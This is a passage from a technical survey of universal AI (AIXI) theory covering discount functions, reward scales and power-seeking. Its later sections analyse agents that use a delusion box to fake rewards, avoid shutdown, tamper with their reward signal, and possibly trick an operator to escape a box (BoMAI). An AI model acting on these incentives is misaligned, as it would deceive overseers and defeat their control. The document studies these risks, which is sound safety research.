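In their example, the agent in cycle 1 weights rewards in cycles 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. In cycle 2, it will weight rewards in cycles 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. In cycle 1 it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing later, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 in cycle 2, or take 1 in cycle 2 and 3 in cycle 3.

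| Rewards in cycles 1, 2 and 3 | Value in cycle 1 | Value in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent goes on because it expects to follow the third sequence, worth 9. In cycle 2 it prefers the second sequence and switches to it, though that sequence was worth only 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this switch takes the 4 instead.

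This reasoning generalizes to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player could improve, after any history, by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter set out to prove that at least one exists in every environment their assumptions allow. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* applies the same approach to agents whose geometric discount factor changes over time.

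But there may be more than one equilibrium. The agent that counted only two cycles and waited forever for a growing reward has two. In one, it would take the reward in any odd-numbered cycle, so it collects 1/2 in the first. In the other, it would take the reward in any even-numbered cycle, so it waits once and collects 2/3. Both are stable because each player waits if it expects the next one to act, and acts if it expects the next one to wait. How the players settle on an equilibrium is therefore another free parameter. The agent must also know all its future weights in advance. Lattimore and Hutter see these problems as a reason to use time-consistent discounting.

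### Experiments in AIXIjs

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions in AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for agents of this kind. They used AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its environment, so that uncertainty about it could not affect the results.

Their environment offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 4 immediately. The second gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Each run lasted 200 cycles. Always taking the small reward earned 792, and always working towards the large one earned 33,000.

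Searching every possible future would have taken too long, so the agent sampled futures using Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method. It looked 10 cycles ahead under geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 under power discounting. The hyperbolic weight was 1/(1 + κ × delay), where a larger κ makes the agent more impatient.

| Discount function | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward |
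|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | α = 0.4 or less | Always took the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric | α = 0.5 | Switched erratically between the two | Not given |
| Geometric | α = 0.6 or more | Always worked towards the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ below 1.8 | Always worked towards the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Planned to start on the large reward next cycle, but never did | 792 |
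| Hyperbolic | κ above 1.8 | Always took the small reward | 792 |
| Power | γₜ = t^(−1.01) | Took the small reward for about 100 cycles, then gradually switched | 15,412 |

The hyperbolic settings here follow Lamont and colleagues' published extended abstract. Their longer paper swaps the two ranges, which does not fit the formula.

At κ = 1.8, the agent planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then spend six cycles earning the large one. When the next cycle came, it took the small reward again and postponed the rest. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination. All 200 of the agent's actions were time-inconsistent, and it earned about 2 per cent of the available reward. They detected no inconsistent actions under geometric or power discounting, as the theory predicts.

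The exact thresholds are less informative, because the discount formulas alone do not explain them. Under the hyperbolic formula with κ = 1.8, the large reward is worth more than 80 from the start, while ten small rewards in a row are worth only about 9. An agent that planned perfectly would go for the large reward. The same is true under the power function, where the large reward is worth more than 100 in the first cycle and seven small ones are worth about 10. The function's effective horizon is about 2^100 times the agent's age, so it cannot explain why the agent was short-sighted for 100 cycles.

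The planner or some detail of the program must have contributed. Lamont and colleagues had to give the planner ten times as many samples for power discounting, because the weights became so small that the search no longer distinguished good actions from bad ones. The experiments show that an agent can procrastinate even when it knows its environment, but a designer could not use them to determine which κ is safe.

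### What an agent can afford to learn

The discount function also determines whether an agent can learn to act well in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter studied weak asymptotic optimality, a standard that lets an agent keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. They showed that no policy that avoids random choices can meet this standard in every deterministic computable environment if discounting is quadratic. Such a policy does exist for geometric discounting, but no computer can run it.

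The reason is the reward an agent gives up by exploring for a whole horizon. Suppose that in one environment, playing up gives a reward of 1/2 and playing down gives slightly less, 1/2 − δ. In another environment, playing down without a break from some cycle t to cycle 2t might unlock a reward of 1 forever. At cycle t, a quadratic discounter still gives half of its weight to rewards after cycle 2t, so missing the higher reward would be a serious mistake. To find out whether that reward exists, the agent has to play down for t cycles, which is as long as it has already lived.

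If the agent keeps exploring this way, its losses never become rare. During the first half of each exploration, its value is at least δ/4 below the best available. By the end of the exploration, those cycles make up a quarter of its life, so its average loss is at least δ/16. If it stops exploring this way, it fails in an environment that offers the prize only after it has stopped. A geometric discounter's horizon doesn't grow, so it can explore in blocks of moderate length that become rarer over time.

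Other guarantees need different horizons. Kim and Lee extend their results on AIQI, the agent that learns without modelling its environment, to discount functions that fall faster than a geometric one and so keep the effective horizon bounded. But the guarantee for Bayesian agents in ergodic Markov environments requires a growing horizon. A one-cycle horizon can free AIXI from a dogmatic prior, but it also prevents all planning. Choosing a discount function therefore also means choosing which of these theorems will apply.

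### The hidden discount in the Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter considered discounting before they settled on limiting the total reward in every environment to 1. They rejected geometric discounting because of its limited horizon and found quadratic discounting more promising. They note that discounting both keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets the relative importance of early and late rewards. Their bound keeps the sum finite directly, and the relative importance of early and late rewards then depends on each environment.

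Under this bound, no environment can reward good performance equally forever. It can give a reward of 0.01 at most 100 times, and if it rewards a million cycles equally, it can give at most a millionth in each. Every environment therefore has a schedule for distributing its limited reward over time, and the universal prior determines how much weight each schedule gets.

The two agents from Legg's thesis show the effect. The quick agent earns half of the available reward from the start. The explorer earns a tenth of it for 90 cycles and all of it afterwards. Suppose they face the same task under two reward schedules. The Early schedule makes 2^(−t) available in cycle t, and the Level schedule makes 1/1,000 available in each of the first 1,000 cycles. The last two columns give each agent's combined score across both schedules, as a multiple of Early's weight.

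| Agent | Value in Early | Value in Level | Score if Level's program is one bit shorter | Score if Level's program is one bit longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Explorer | 0.1 | 0.919 | 1.94 | 0.56 |

The explorer counts as more intelligent if Level has a shorter program than Early, and the quick agent does if Early's program is shorter. With an explicit discount function, a reader could see which kind of agent scores higher. In the Legg-Hutter measure, that depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate in general.

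The bound also allows environments in which the measure has no time preference. For example, an environment can offer a single reward that grows from 1/2 towards 1 as the agent waits, since the total stays below 1. Waiting one more cycle always earns a little more, but a policy that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. The problem of the lazy immortal agent therefore arises again, even though the measure was designed to need no horizon.

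Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that the real universe has no reason to keep an agent's total reward below 1. They reply that a separate goal system could enforce the limit, and that geometric or harmonic discounting would be a simple way to do it. Anyone who uses geometric discounting for this still has to choose α. Lattimore and Hutter call the approach without an explicit discount elegant, because environments can express more complex preferences about time than a discount function can, but add that a discount function lets the person in charge explicitly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

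## What do the scale and source of reward decide?

Besides a way to discount rewards over time, the theory needs a numerical scale for them and something that produces them. The zero point of the scale matters for AIXI because some environments in its mixture may stop producing percepts, whereas in ordinary decision theory it is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale.

### Why AIXI's class includes environments that stop

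To calculate even a lower bound on the universal mixture ξ, a computer has to list the programs that describe environments, run them, and add up the weights of those that have produced the percepts so far. Some of these programs stop producing percepts. For example, a program might search forever for a whole number with a property that no whole number has. No algorithm can remove all such programs from the list, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

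A theorist could define a mixture that leaves these programs out without providing a way to find them. Leike and Hutter (*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, 2015) analyse such a mixture for sequence prediction and prove that on some reference machines no computer can approximate it, even by refining its estimates forever. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's prior in this way, including a normalised version that rescales the next symbol's probabilities to add up to one. But normalising is only one way to treat the missing probability.

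### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets semimeasure loss, the missing probability, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, because an agent that receives no percept cannot act again. The paper also models death as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 in every later cycle, and it proves that every policy has the same value in both models. Value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and an interaction that has ended adds nothing to the sum, just as a reward of 0 would. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't assign one.

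Two theorems follow for AIμ, the version of AIXI that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction immediately, as long as another action has nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Suppose an agent can either wait, receiving a reward of 0.3 in every cycle, or quit. We scale values so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. The table shows what happens if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward.

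| Reward range | Value of waiting | Value of quitting if the interaction ends | Value of quitting if the lowest reward follows forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −1 |

If quitting ends the interaction, the agent waits under the first range and quits under the second. If quitting leads to the lowest reward forever, it waits under both.

The constant is harmless in the last column because the probabilities there add up to one. Some percept arrives in every cycle whatever the agent does, so adding c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount. With semimeasure loss, a policy collects the extra c only while the interaction lasts:

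new value = old value + c × S(π)

Here S(π) is the expected discount weight of the cycles in which policy π receives a percept. A positive constant favours policies that survive longer, and a negative one favours those that die sooner.

The same formula applies to risks short of certain death. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous environment", action 1 gives a safe reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. With discount γₜ = 2^(−t), S is 1 if the agent always chooses action 1 and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 if it always chooses action 2. Adding c to every reward changes the values of these two policies from 1 and 2/3 to 1 + c and 2/3 + c/3, so the risky policy is better when c is below −1/2. If we subtract 1, for example, the rewards become 0 and 1, and the agent accepts an even chance of death in every cycle even though no reward is negative.

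Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as a parameter of the agent's drive for self-preservation and tentatively suggest using it as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of continuing to improve, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden behaviour in advance. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous. The device also assumes that the agent expects shutdown to end its percepts. An agent that expected a long run of low rewards after shutdown would have no reason to seek shutdown, as the last column of the table shows.

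### Why survivors believe they are safe

An agent that has to learn its environment can never observe its own death. Suppose AIXI is in the perilous environment and also considers a safe version, in which action 2 always gives a reward of 2. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds in favour of the safe version double, because that version gave the percept a probability of 1 and the perilous one gave it 1/2. After AIXI survives ten such actions, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024, but the true chance of dying next time is still one half.

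Martin and colleagues prove that this happens generally. As long as AIXI survives, the probability it assigns to a risky environment never rises relative to the probability it assigns to the normalised, safe version. Its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. The more risks it survives, the more its behaviour can differ from the behaviour of an agent that knows the danger.

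This applies only to actions that AIXI takes. If one action is safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI may never jump. The safe action gives the same percepts whether or not the jump is fatal, so AIXI's belief that it would die if it jumped doesn't change. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but not that it is immortal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

This learning is less strange if the missing probability represents ignorance. A hypothesis that gave each percept a probability of 1/2 has predicted worse than one that gave it 1, so it loses weight under Bayes' rule. The harder question is how an agent should choose an action when its hypotheses leave some probability unassigned.

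Wyeth and Hutter treat such a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability over the possible continuations differently. They then evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that in this setting equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. An agent that maximises this value acts as though the worst continuation will follow whenever a hypothesis stops making predictions.

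In the perilous environment the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Suppose an agent always takes action 2 and the hypothesis stops after k rewards of 2. With γₜ = 2^(−t), the discounted total is

2 × (1 − 2^(−k)) + 1 × 2^(−k) = 2 − 2^(−k)

The probability of stopping after exactly k rewards is 2^(−(k+1)). The Choquet value is therefore

Σ 2^(−(k+1)) × (2 − 2^(−k)) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

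where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Always taking action 1 involves no missing probability, so it is worth 1 however we interpret the loss.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction ends | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
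| Probabilities rescaled to add up to one | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether 0 is on the list of possible rewards, and no action in this environment gives a reward of 0. If the lowest reward on the list is m, always taking action 2 has a Choquet value of 2(1 + m)/3, so it is better than action 1 when m is above 1/2. Adding a constant to every reward on the list no longer affects the choice, because it raises the worst continuation by the same amount, but the designer still has to decide which rewards belong on the list.

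Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value equals the standard value whenever no reward is negative and 0 is possible. With the usual reward range of 0 to 1, an agent therefore behaves the same way whether it treats the loss as death or is pessimistic about what it doesn't know. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage when some rewards are negative, because a computer can then approximate the Choquet value of a policy from below, but generally not the standard value. But Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be better.

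Researchers have not settled on one treatment of missing probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still interprets it as the chance that no further symbol appears. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies how errors in an approximate predictor affect an agent's decisions, and assumes that probabilities add up to one. Suwandi notes that extending the results to AIXI requires specifying a treatment of missing probability, a reward convention, and a horizon or discount function.

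### A penalty that nobody pays

A design can also deliberately include a reward that the agent never receives. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a variant of AIXI whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior also allows a large negative reward, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, trying something new can improve its reward only slightly but, under its prior, might lead to −L.

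Suppose that L = 99 and a familiar routine gives the agent a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. A new plan would give −99 in every cycle with probability p, and 1 in every cycle otherwise. Its expected reward per cycle is 1 − 100p, so the agent rejects it if p is above 0.1 per cent. If the lowest reward the agent considered possible were 0, it would reject the plan only if p were above 10 per cent.

Whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, it lets a trusted mentor choose the action. It also defers to a mentor at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor in almost all cycles. They also prove that certain simple kinds of event can happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control. A kind of event is simple if a short program can recognise it, so the range of events covered depends on the reference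 machine.

The size of L also matters if the agent has only an approximate predictor. Suwandi shows that the possible error in the agent's expected value grows in proportion to L + 1. For the same limit on the predictor's error, the possible error in value is 100 times as large with L = 99 as with L = 0, so the agent needs a wider safety margin to defer whenever an ideal agent would.

### Mirror-image environments

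The range of rewards also affects the Legg-Hutter measure. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can score below zero, and an agent that ignores its rewards can score well by luck. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the range to −1 to 1. Every environment μ then has a mirror image, μ̄, in which each reward has the opposite sign. Every policy π likewise has a mirror image, π̄, which treats punishments as rewards and rewards as punishments. They prove that

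V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

They then require the reference machine to give an environment and its mirror image the same complexity:

K(μ) = K(μ̄)

Given a suitable encoding of percepts and actions, any universal machine can be modified to meet this condition. In the new machine, every program starts with an extra bit that determines whether its rewards change sign, so each program has a mirror image of the same length.

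On a symmetric machine, π̄ scores −Υ(π), and any policy that ignores its rewards scores 0. Earlier, the constant policy scored 1/16 on one machine and 1/64 on another because the weight of the environment Repeat differed. If Repeat and its mirror image both have weight 1/8, the constant policy earns 1/8 × 1/2 in one and −1/8 × 1/2 in the other, and the two amounts cancel. The same happens for every other pair of mirror-image environments, so the constant, switching and random policies all score 0 on every symmetric machine.

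The condition gives the scale a natural zero but doesn't determine the rest of the ranking. It doesn't limit how much weight chess and its mirror image get relative to another game and its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter suggest measuring chess ability by choosing a machine that makes chess easy to program. They also leave open whether to use the absolute value of the score. An agent that reliably earns the lowest possible reward performs terribly, but it may need as much skill as one that earns the highest. Similarly, a student needs to know the answers to get every question on a true-or-false test wrong.

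They outline a similar condition for actions, under which swapping the names of two actions leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. HeavenHell is a pair of environments in which the agent's first action leads to permanent reward or permanent failure, and swapping the two actions turns one environment into the other. On a machine that meets the condition, both environments therefore have the same weight. If they are the only candidates, AIXI's choice of first action depends on its tie-breaking rule.

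### The delusion box

So far, the agent could not alter rewards on their way from the environment, but real agents may be able to tamper with their own sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent's input. As part of each action, the agent can send the box a program that replaces the environment's output with anything the agent likes.

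They compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions, which assign a value to each history.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest percept | Sets the reward to 1 forever |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
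| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces an easily predictable stream |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh the probability P that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If the agent could earn an average of 0.5 honestly in a world with a box, leaving the box alone is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 2/3.

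The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because its utility halves with every cycle of delay. If it could fake success in 3 cycles but would need 10 to achieve it, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough. Replacing the reward signal with a utility computed from observations does not prevent this, because the observations also pass through the box.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than learning how the rest of the environment works. The knowledge-seeking agent has an incentive to avoid the box. It already knows what its own program will make the box produce, so it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output.

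Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than fully proving them, and they assume that the agents have already explored enough to find the box. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that knows its environment. Of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward and still receive other information about the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so lose that information.

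In a second model, the environment can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only alternative to the reinforcement-learning agent is a simple program that always sets its own reward to 0. The box gives the agent a reward of 1 as long as its code stays intact, so its total reward depends only on keeping its code intact. With full knowledge of its environment, the agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is survival. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change this, because the interaction would still continue after the code was replaced, and the replacement program would still receive the lowest reward.

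A common reply is to base utility on the agent's model of the environment rather than on its observations. An agent that wants a clean room would then gain nothing from a false picture of one if its model represented the picture as false. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that this is the natural way to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward. This approach requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously anyway, in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. The designer still has to specify which features of the model have value.

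### Seeking knowledge

Making knowledge the goal instead of reward avoids having to specify which outcomes are good, but it still requires choosing how to measure knowledge. Leike and Hutter describe an entropy-seeking agent, which maximises the unpredictability of its future percepts, and an information-seeking agent, which maximises how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Leike notes that the two goals coincide if every environment in the class is deterministic.

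Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents behave differently when percepts contain noise. Suppose one lever shows the result of a fair coin toss, and another reveals which of two environments the agent is in. The agent initially gives these environments probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit every time, while the second lever's result has an entropy of about 0.47 bits the first time and none afterwards. An entropy-seeking agent therefore pulls the first lever forever and learns nothing, while an information-seeking agent pulls the second.

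Missing probability can mislead an entropy-seeking agent too. In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α produces percept 0 in one environment and percept 1 in the other, but in both it produces nothing 90 per cent of the time. Action β produces percept 0 half the time and nothing otherwise, in both environments. The environments are equally likely, so only α can help the agent tell them apart. But if we calculate entropy without normalising the probabilities, α scores

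−2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.43

and β scores −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5. The agent chooses β because the formula counts part of the missing probability as knowledge. After normalisation, α scores 1 and β scores 0, so the agent chooses α.

An information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. But how much it expects to learn from a percept depends on its prior, and therefore on the reference machine. It also needs a horizon. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, for example, counts only what it will know a fixed number of cycles from now.

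### AIXI with any utility function

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI by replacing the sum of discounted rewards with any utility function u that meets certain conditions. u assigns a number to each complete history, and the agent maximises the expected value of u under the universal mixture. If the agent treats missing probability as death, u must also assign a utility to every history that could end early. The value of death is then an explicit choice rather than 0 by default.

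Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent computes utility only from its observations, but a history also records the agent's actions. A designer could therefore make u penalise any action that programs a delusion box, but would have to recognise all such actions in advance.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a single undiscounted reward that keeps growing towards 1 until the agent takes it. It is always better to wait one more cycle, as with the growing reward in the Legg-Hutter measure.

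An optimal policy exists if the utility function u is continuous and never negative. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous. With discount weights γₜ = 2^(−t), for example, rewards after cycle 10 can change the total by at most 2^(−10), about 0.001. A reward that grows the longer the agent waits to collect it is not continuous, because after a million cycles of waiting the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

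A continuous utility function is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose a history has a utility of 1 if the agent ever takes action 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is not continuous, because however long the agent has gone without taking action 1, the utility can still turn out to be either 0 or 1. But taking action 1 immediately is an optimal policy.

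## Which choices make an agent seek power?

An agent whose only goal is to take action 1 once needs little power, but most goals seem to require more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that survival, resources and better technology would help an agent with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. The theorems that support it depend on reward maximisation and also on how far ahead the agent looks, which goals count as likely, and how someone divides the world into states. Designers might therefore be able to avoid power-seeking by choosing these parameters differently.

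### Power as average value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They use Markov decision processes, environments with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent knows the environment and always sees which state it is in. A reward function R gives each state a reward, and the agent discounts geometrically by a factor α (which Turner and colleagues call γ). If V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, then

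POWER(s) = (1 − α)/α × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, and someone has to choose that distribution. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A final state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. A hub that leads to three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. But suppose the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 in a certain final state and 0 everywhere else. That final state has a power of 1, the highest possible, although the agent has no options there.

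Power also depends on what the agent knows. Turner and colleagues note that it seems wrong to say a person has the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. They therefore define a second version of power, which counts only the policies the agent can find. In their example with five final states and uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the final states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. AIXI has to learn its environment, so its power in this sense would depend on its prior.

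### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner and colleagues do not claim that seeking power is optimal for every reward function. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if it is optimal for at least as many of these permutations. Their main results have different conditions on the discount:

- **Any α from 0 to 1.** Suppose that for everything the agent could do after action b, there is a counterpart after action a: the agent visits the same states at the same times, once we swap certain pairs of states. If the agent cannot reach the states behind either action in any other way, a tends to be optimal over b.
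- **α approaching 1.** Only the states or cycles in which the agent can stay forever now matter. If one set of them contains a copy of another, separate set, the agent tends to end up in the larger set, however long it takes to get there.

Both proofs rely on symmetry. Swapping the pairs of states turns every reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many must favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

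The second result implies that far-sighted agents tend to avoid any particular final state if they could reach others. Designers often represent shutdown as a final state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which moving towards a ghost leads straight to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's score.

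These results assume an agent that follows an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

### A hub with three exits

A small example shows what the discount contributes. In its first move, an agent can go to a final state, A, or to a hub, H. From the hub it goes on to one of three other final states, B, C or D. All five states have independent uniform rewards. Let M be the highest of the rewards in B, C and D. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1, going to A is worth R(A) and going to the hub is worth

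(1 − α) × R(H) + α × M

Since R(A) is uniform, the probability that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. The probability that the hub is the better choice is therefore the average of the expression above:

(1 − α) × 1/2 + α × 3/4 = 1/2 + α/4

At α = 0 only the first reward counts, so the probability is 1/2. It rises to 0.725 at α = 0.9 and approaches 3/4 as α approaches 1. The hub's power is 3/4 for every α above 0, but it has little effect on the agent's choice when α is small.

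The theorem that holds for every α does not cover this example, because the agent reaches A one cycle sooner than it could reach B, C or D. Suppose the five rewards are 1, 0.98, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, in any of the 120 possible orders. The hub is better in 90 of these orders as α approaches 1, but A is better in 66 of them at α = 0.5.

Even for α near 1, the more powerful option may not be the more likely choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour.

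### Skewed rewards

The limit of 3/4 holds for any continuous reward distribution, as long as the rewards in A, B, C and D are drawn from it independently, because each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The limit can change if the states' rewards come from different distributions. Suppose the designers try to make A attractive, so that R(A) is the highest of nine uniform draws, which averages 0.9, while B, C and D each get one draw. Only three of the twelve draws belong to states behind the hub, so the probability that the hub is optimal approaches 1/4 as α approaches 1.

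The shape of the reward distribution matters when seeking power is risky. Suppose the agent has a 40 per cent chance of ending up in a state with no reward on its way to the hub. With uniform rewards and α near 1, the hub is then optimal with probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. If each final state instead has a reward of either 0 or 1, the result depends on how common a reward of 1 is. When its probability is 1 per cent, the agent prefers the hub in about 75 per cent of the cases in which it has a preference. When its probability is 99 per cent, the agent prefers the hub in only about 1 per cent of those cases, because A almost certainly has a reward of 1.

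Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls such agents "hard to please" and "easy to please", and proves that the problem is general. Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries an agent could bring about in it. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

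| Agent's utilities | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first situation, and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. So no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose without more information about how those goals arise.

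Turner and colleagues' model gives the shutdown state a random reward, like any other state, whereas AIXI gives death a fixed value of 0. If A is death, with that value, the hub is almost always better when the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and almost never better when they lie between −1 and 0.

### Taking control of the reward

AIXI's goal is to collect reward, but it has to learn what produces that reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that this leads to a different kind of power-seeking. Suppose people give an agent a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". It then has an incentive to take control of how it receives its reward.

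*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes two hypotheses that such an agent might consider: that its reward is what a human operator gives, or that it is the number a computer stores. Both predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the computer, so without tampering, the prior alone determines their relative odds.

Suppose honest work earns 0.8 in every cycle. If the stored number is what counts, tampering earns 1 in every cycle. If the operator's reward is what counts, tampering earns 0. The agent can try it for one cycle and return to honest work if it fails. Let q be the probability of the stored-number hypothesis. Trying is worth q + (1 − q) × 0.8α, so the agent tries if

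q/(1 − q) > 4 × (1 − α)

| Discount factor α | Lowest q at which the agent tries tampering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.4% |

The prior and the horizon together determine whether the agent is deterred. At α = 0.99, it is enough for the program for the stored-number hypothesis to be 5 bits longer than its rival, but at α = 0.999 it must be 8 bits longer. If the computer does pass on whatever number it stores, the agent's first attempt succeeds and it has no reason to return to honest work.

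An agent that controls its reward still has a reason to protect it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. This conclusion depends on several conditions, only some of which concern free parameters.

| What the argument requires | Free parameter | What happens without it |
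|---|---|---|
| The agent learns its goal from a signal that it could alter | Reward source | The agent cannot mistake the signal for the goal, but someone has to specify the goal in another way |
| The stored-number hypothesis has enough initial weight | Reference machine, through the prior | The agent never finds tampering worth a try |
| Later rewards count enough to repay the cost of trying | Discount function or horizon | The agent tampers only if it is already fairly sure of success |
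| Some sequence of actions leads to control of the reward | Action space and environment class | The agent has an incentive but no means |
| The agent can overcome people who resist | None, since this is a matter of ability | People can stop it |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* reports the assumption that an advanced agent would probably beat a suboptimal one if winning is possible. That is plausible when both agents have equal resources, but people could design the contest so that the advanced agent has no winning move.

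*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* tries to limit power-seeking with BoMAI, an agent that acts inside a closed-off box and maximises only the current episode's reward. Any power it seeks should be confined to the box. But BoMAI might still suspect that it could trick the operator into leaving the message of the episode behind and, once outside the room, starting a process that changes the number stored as its reward. A short horizon does not remove this danger, because the agent may believe the change would affect the current episode's reward. Its prior also has to favour the hypothesis that the operator's reward is what counts.

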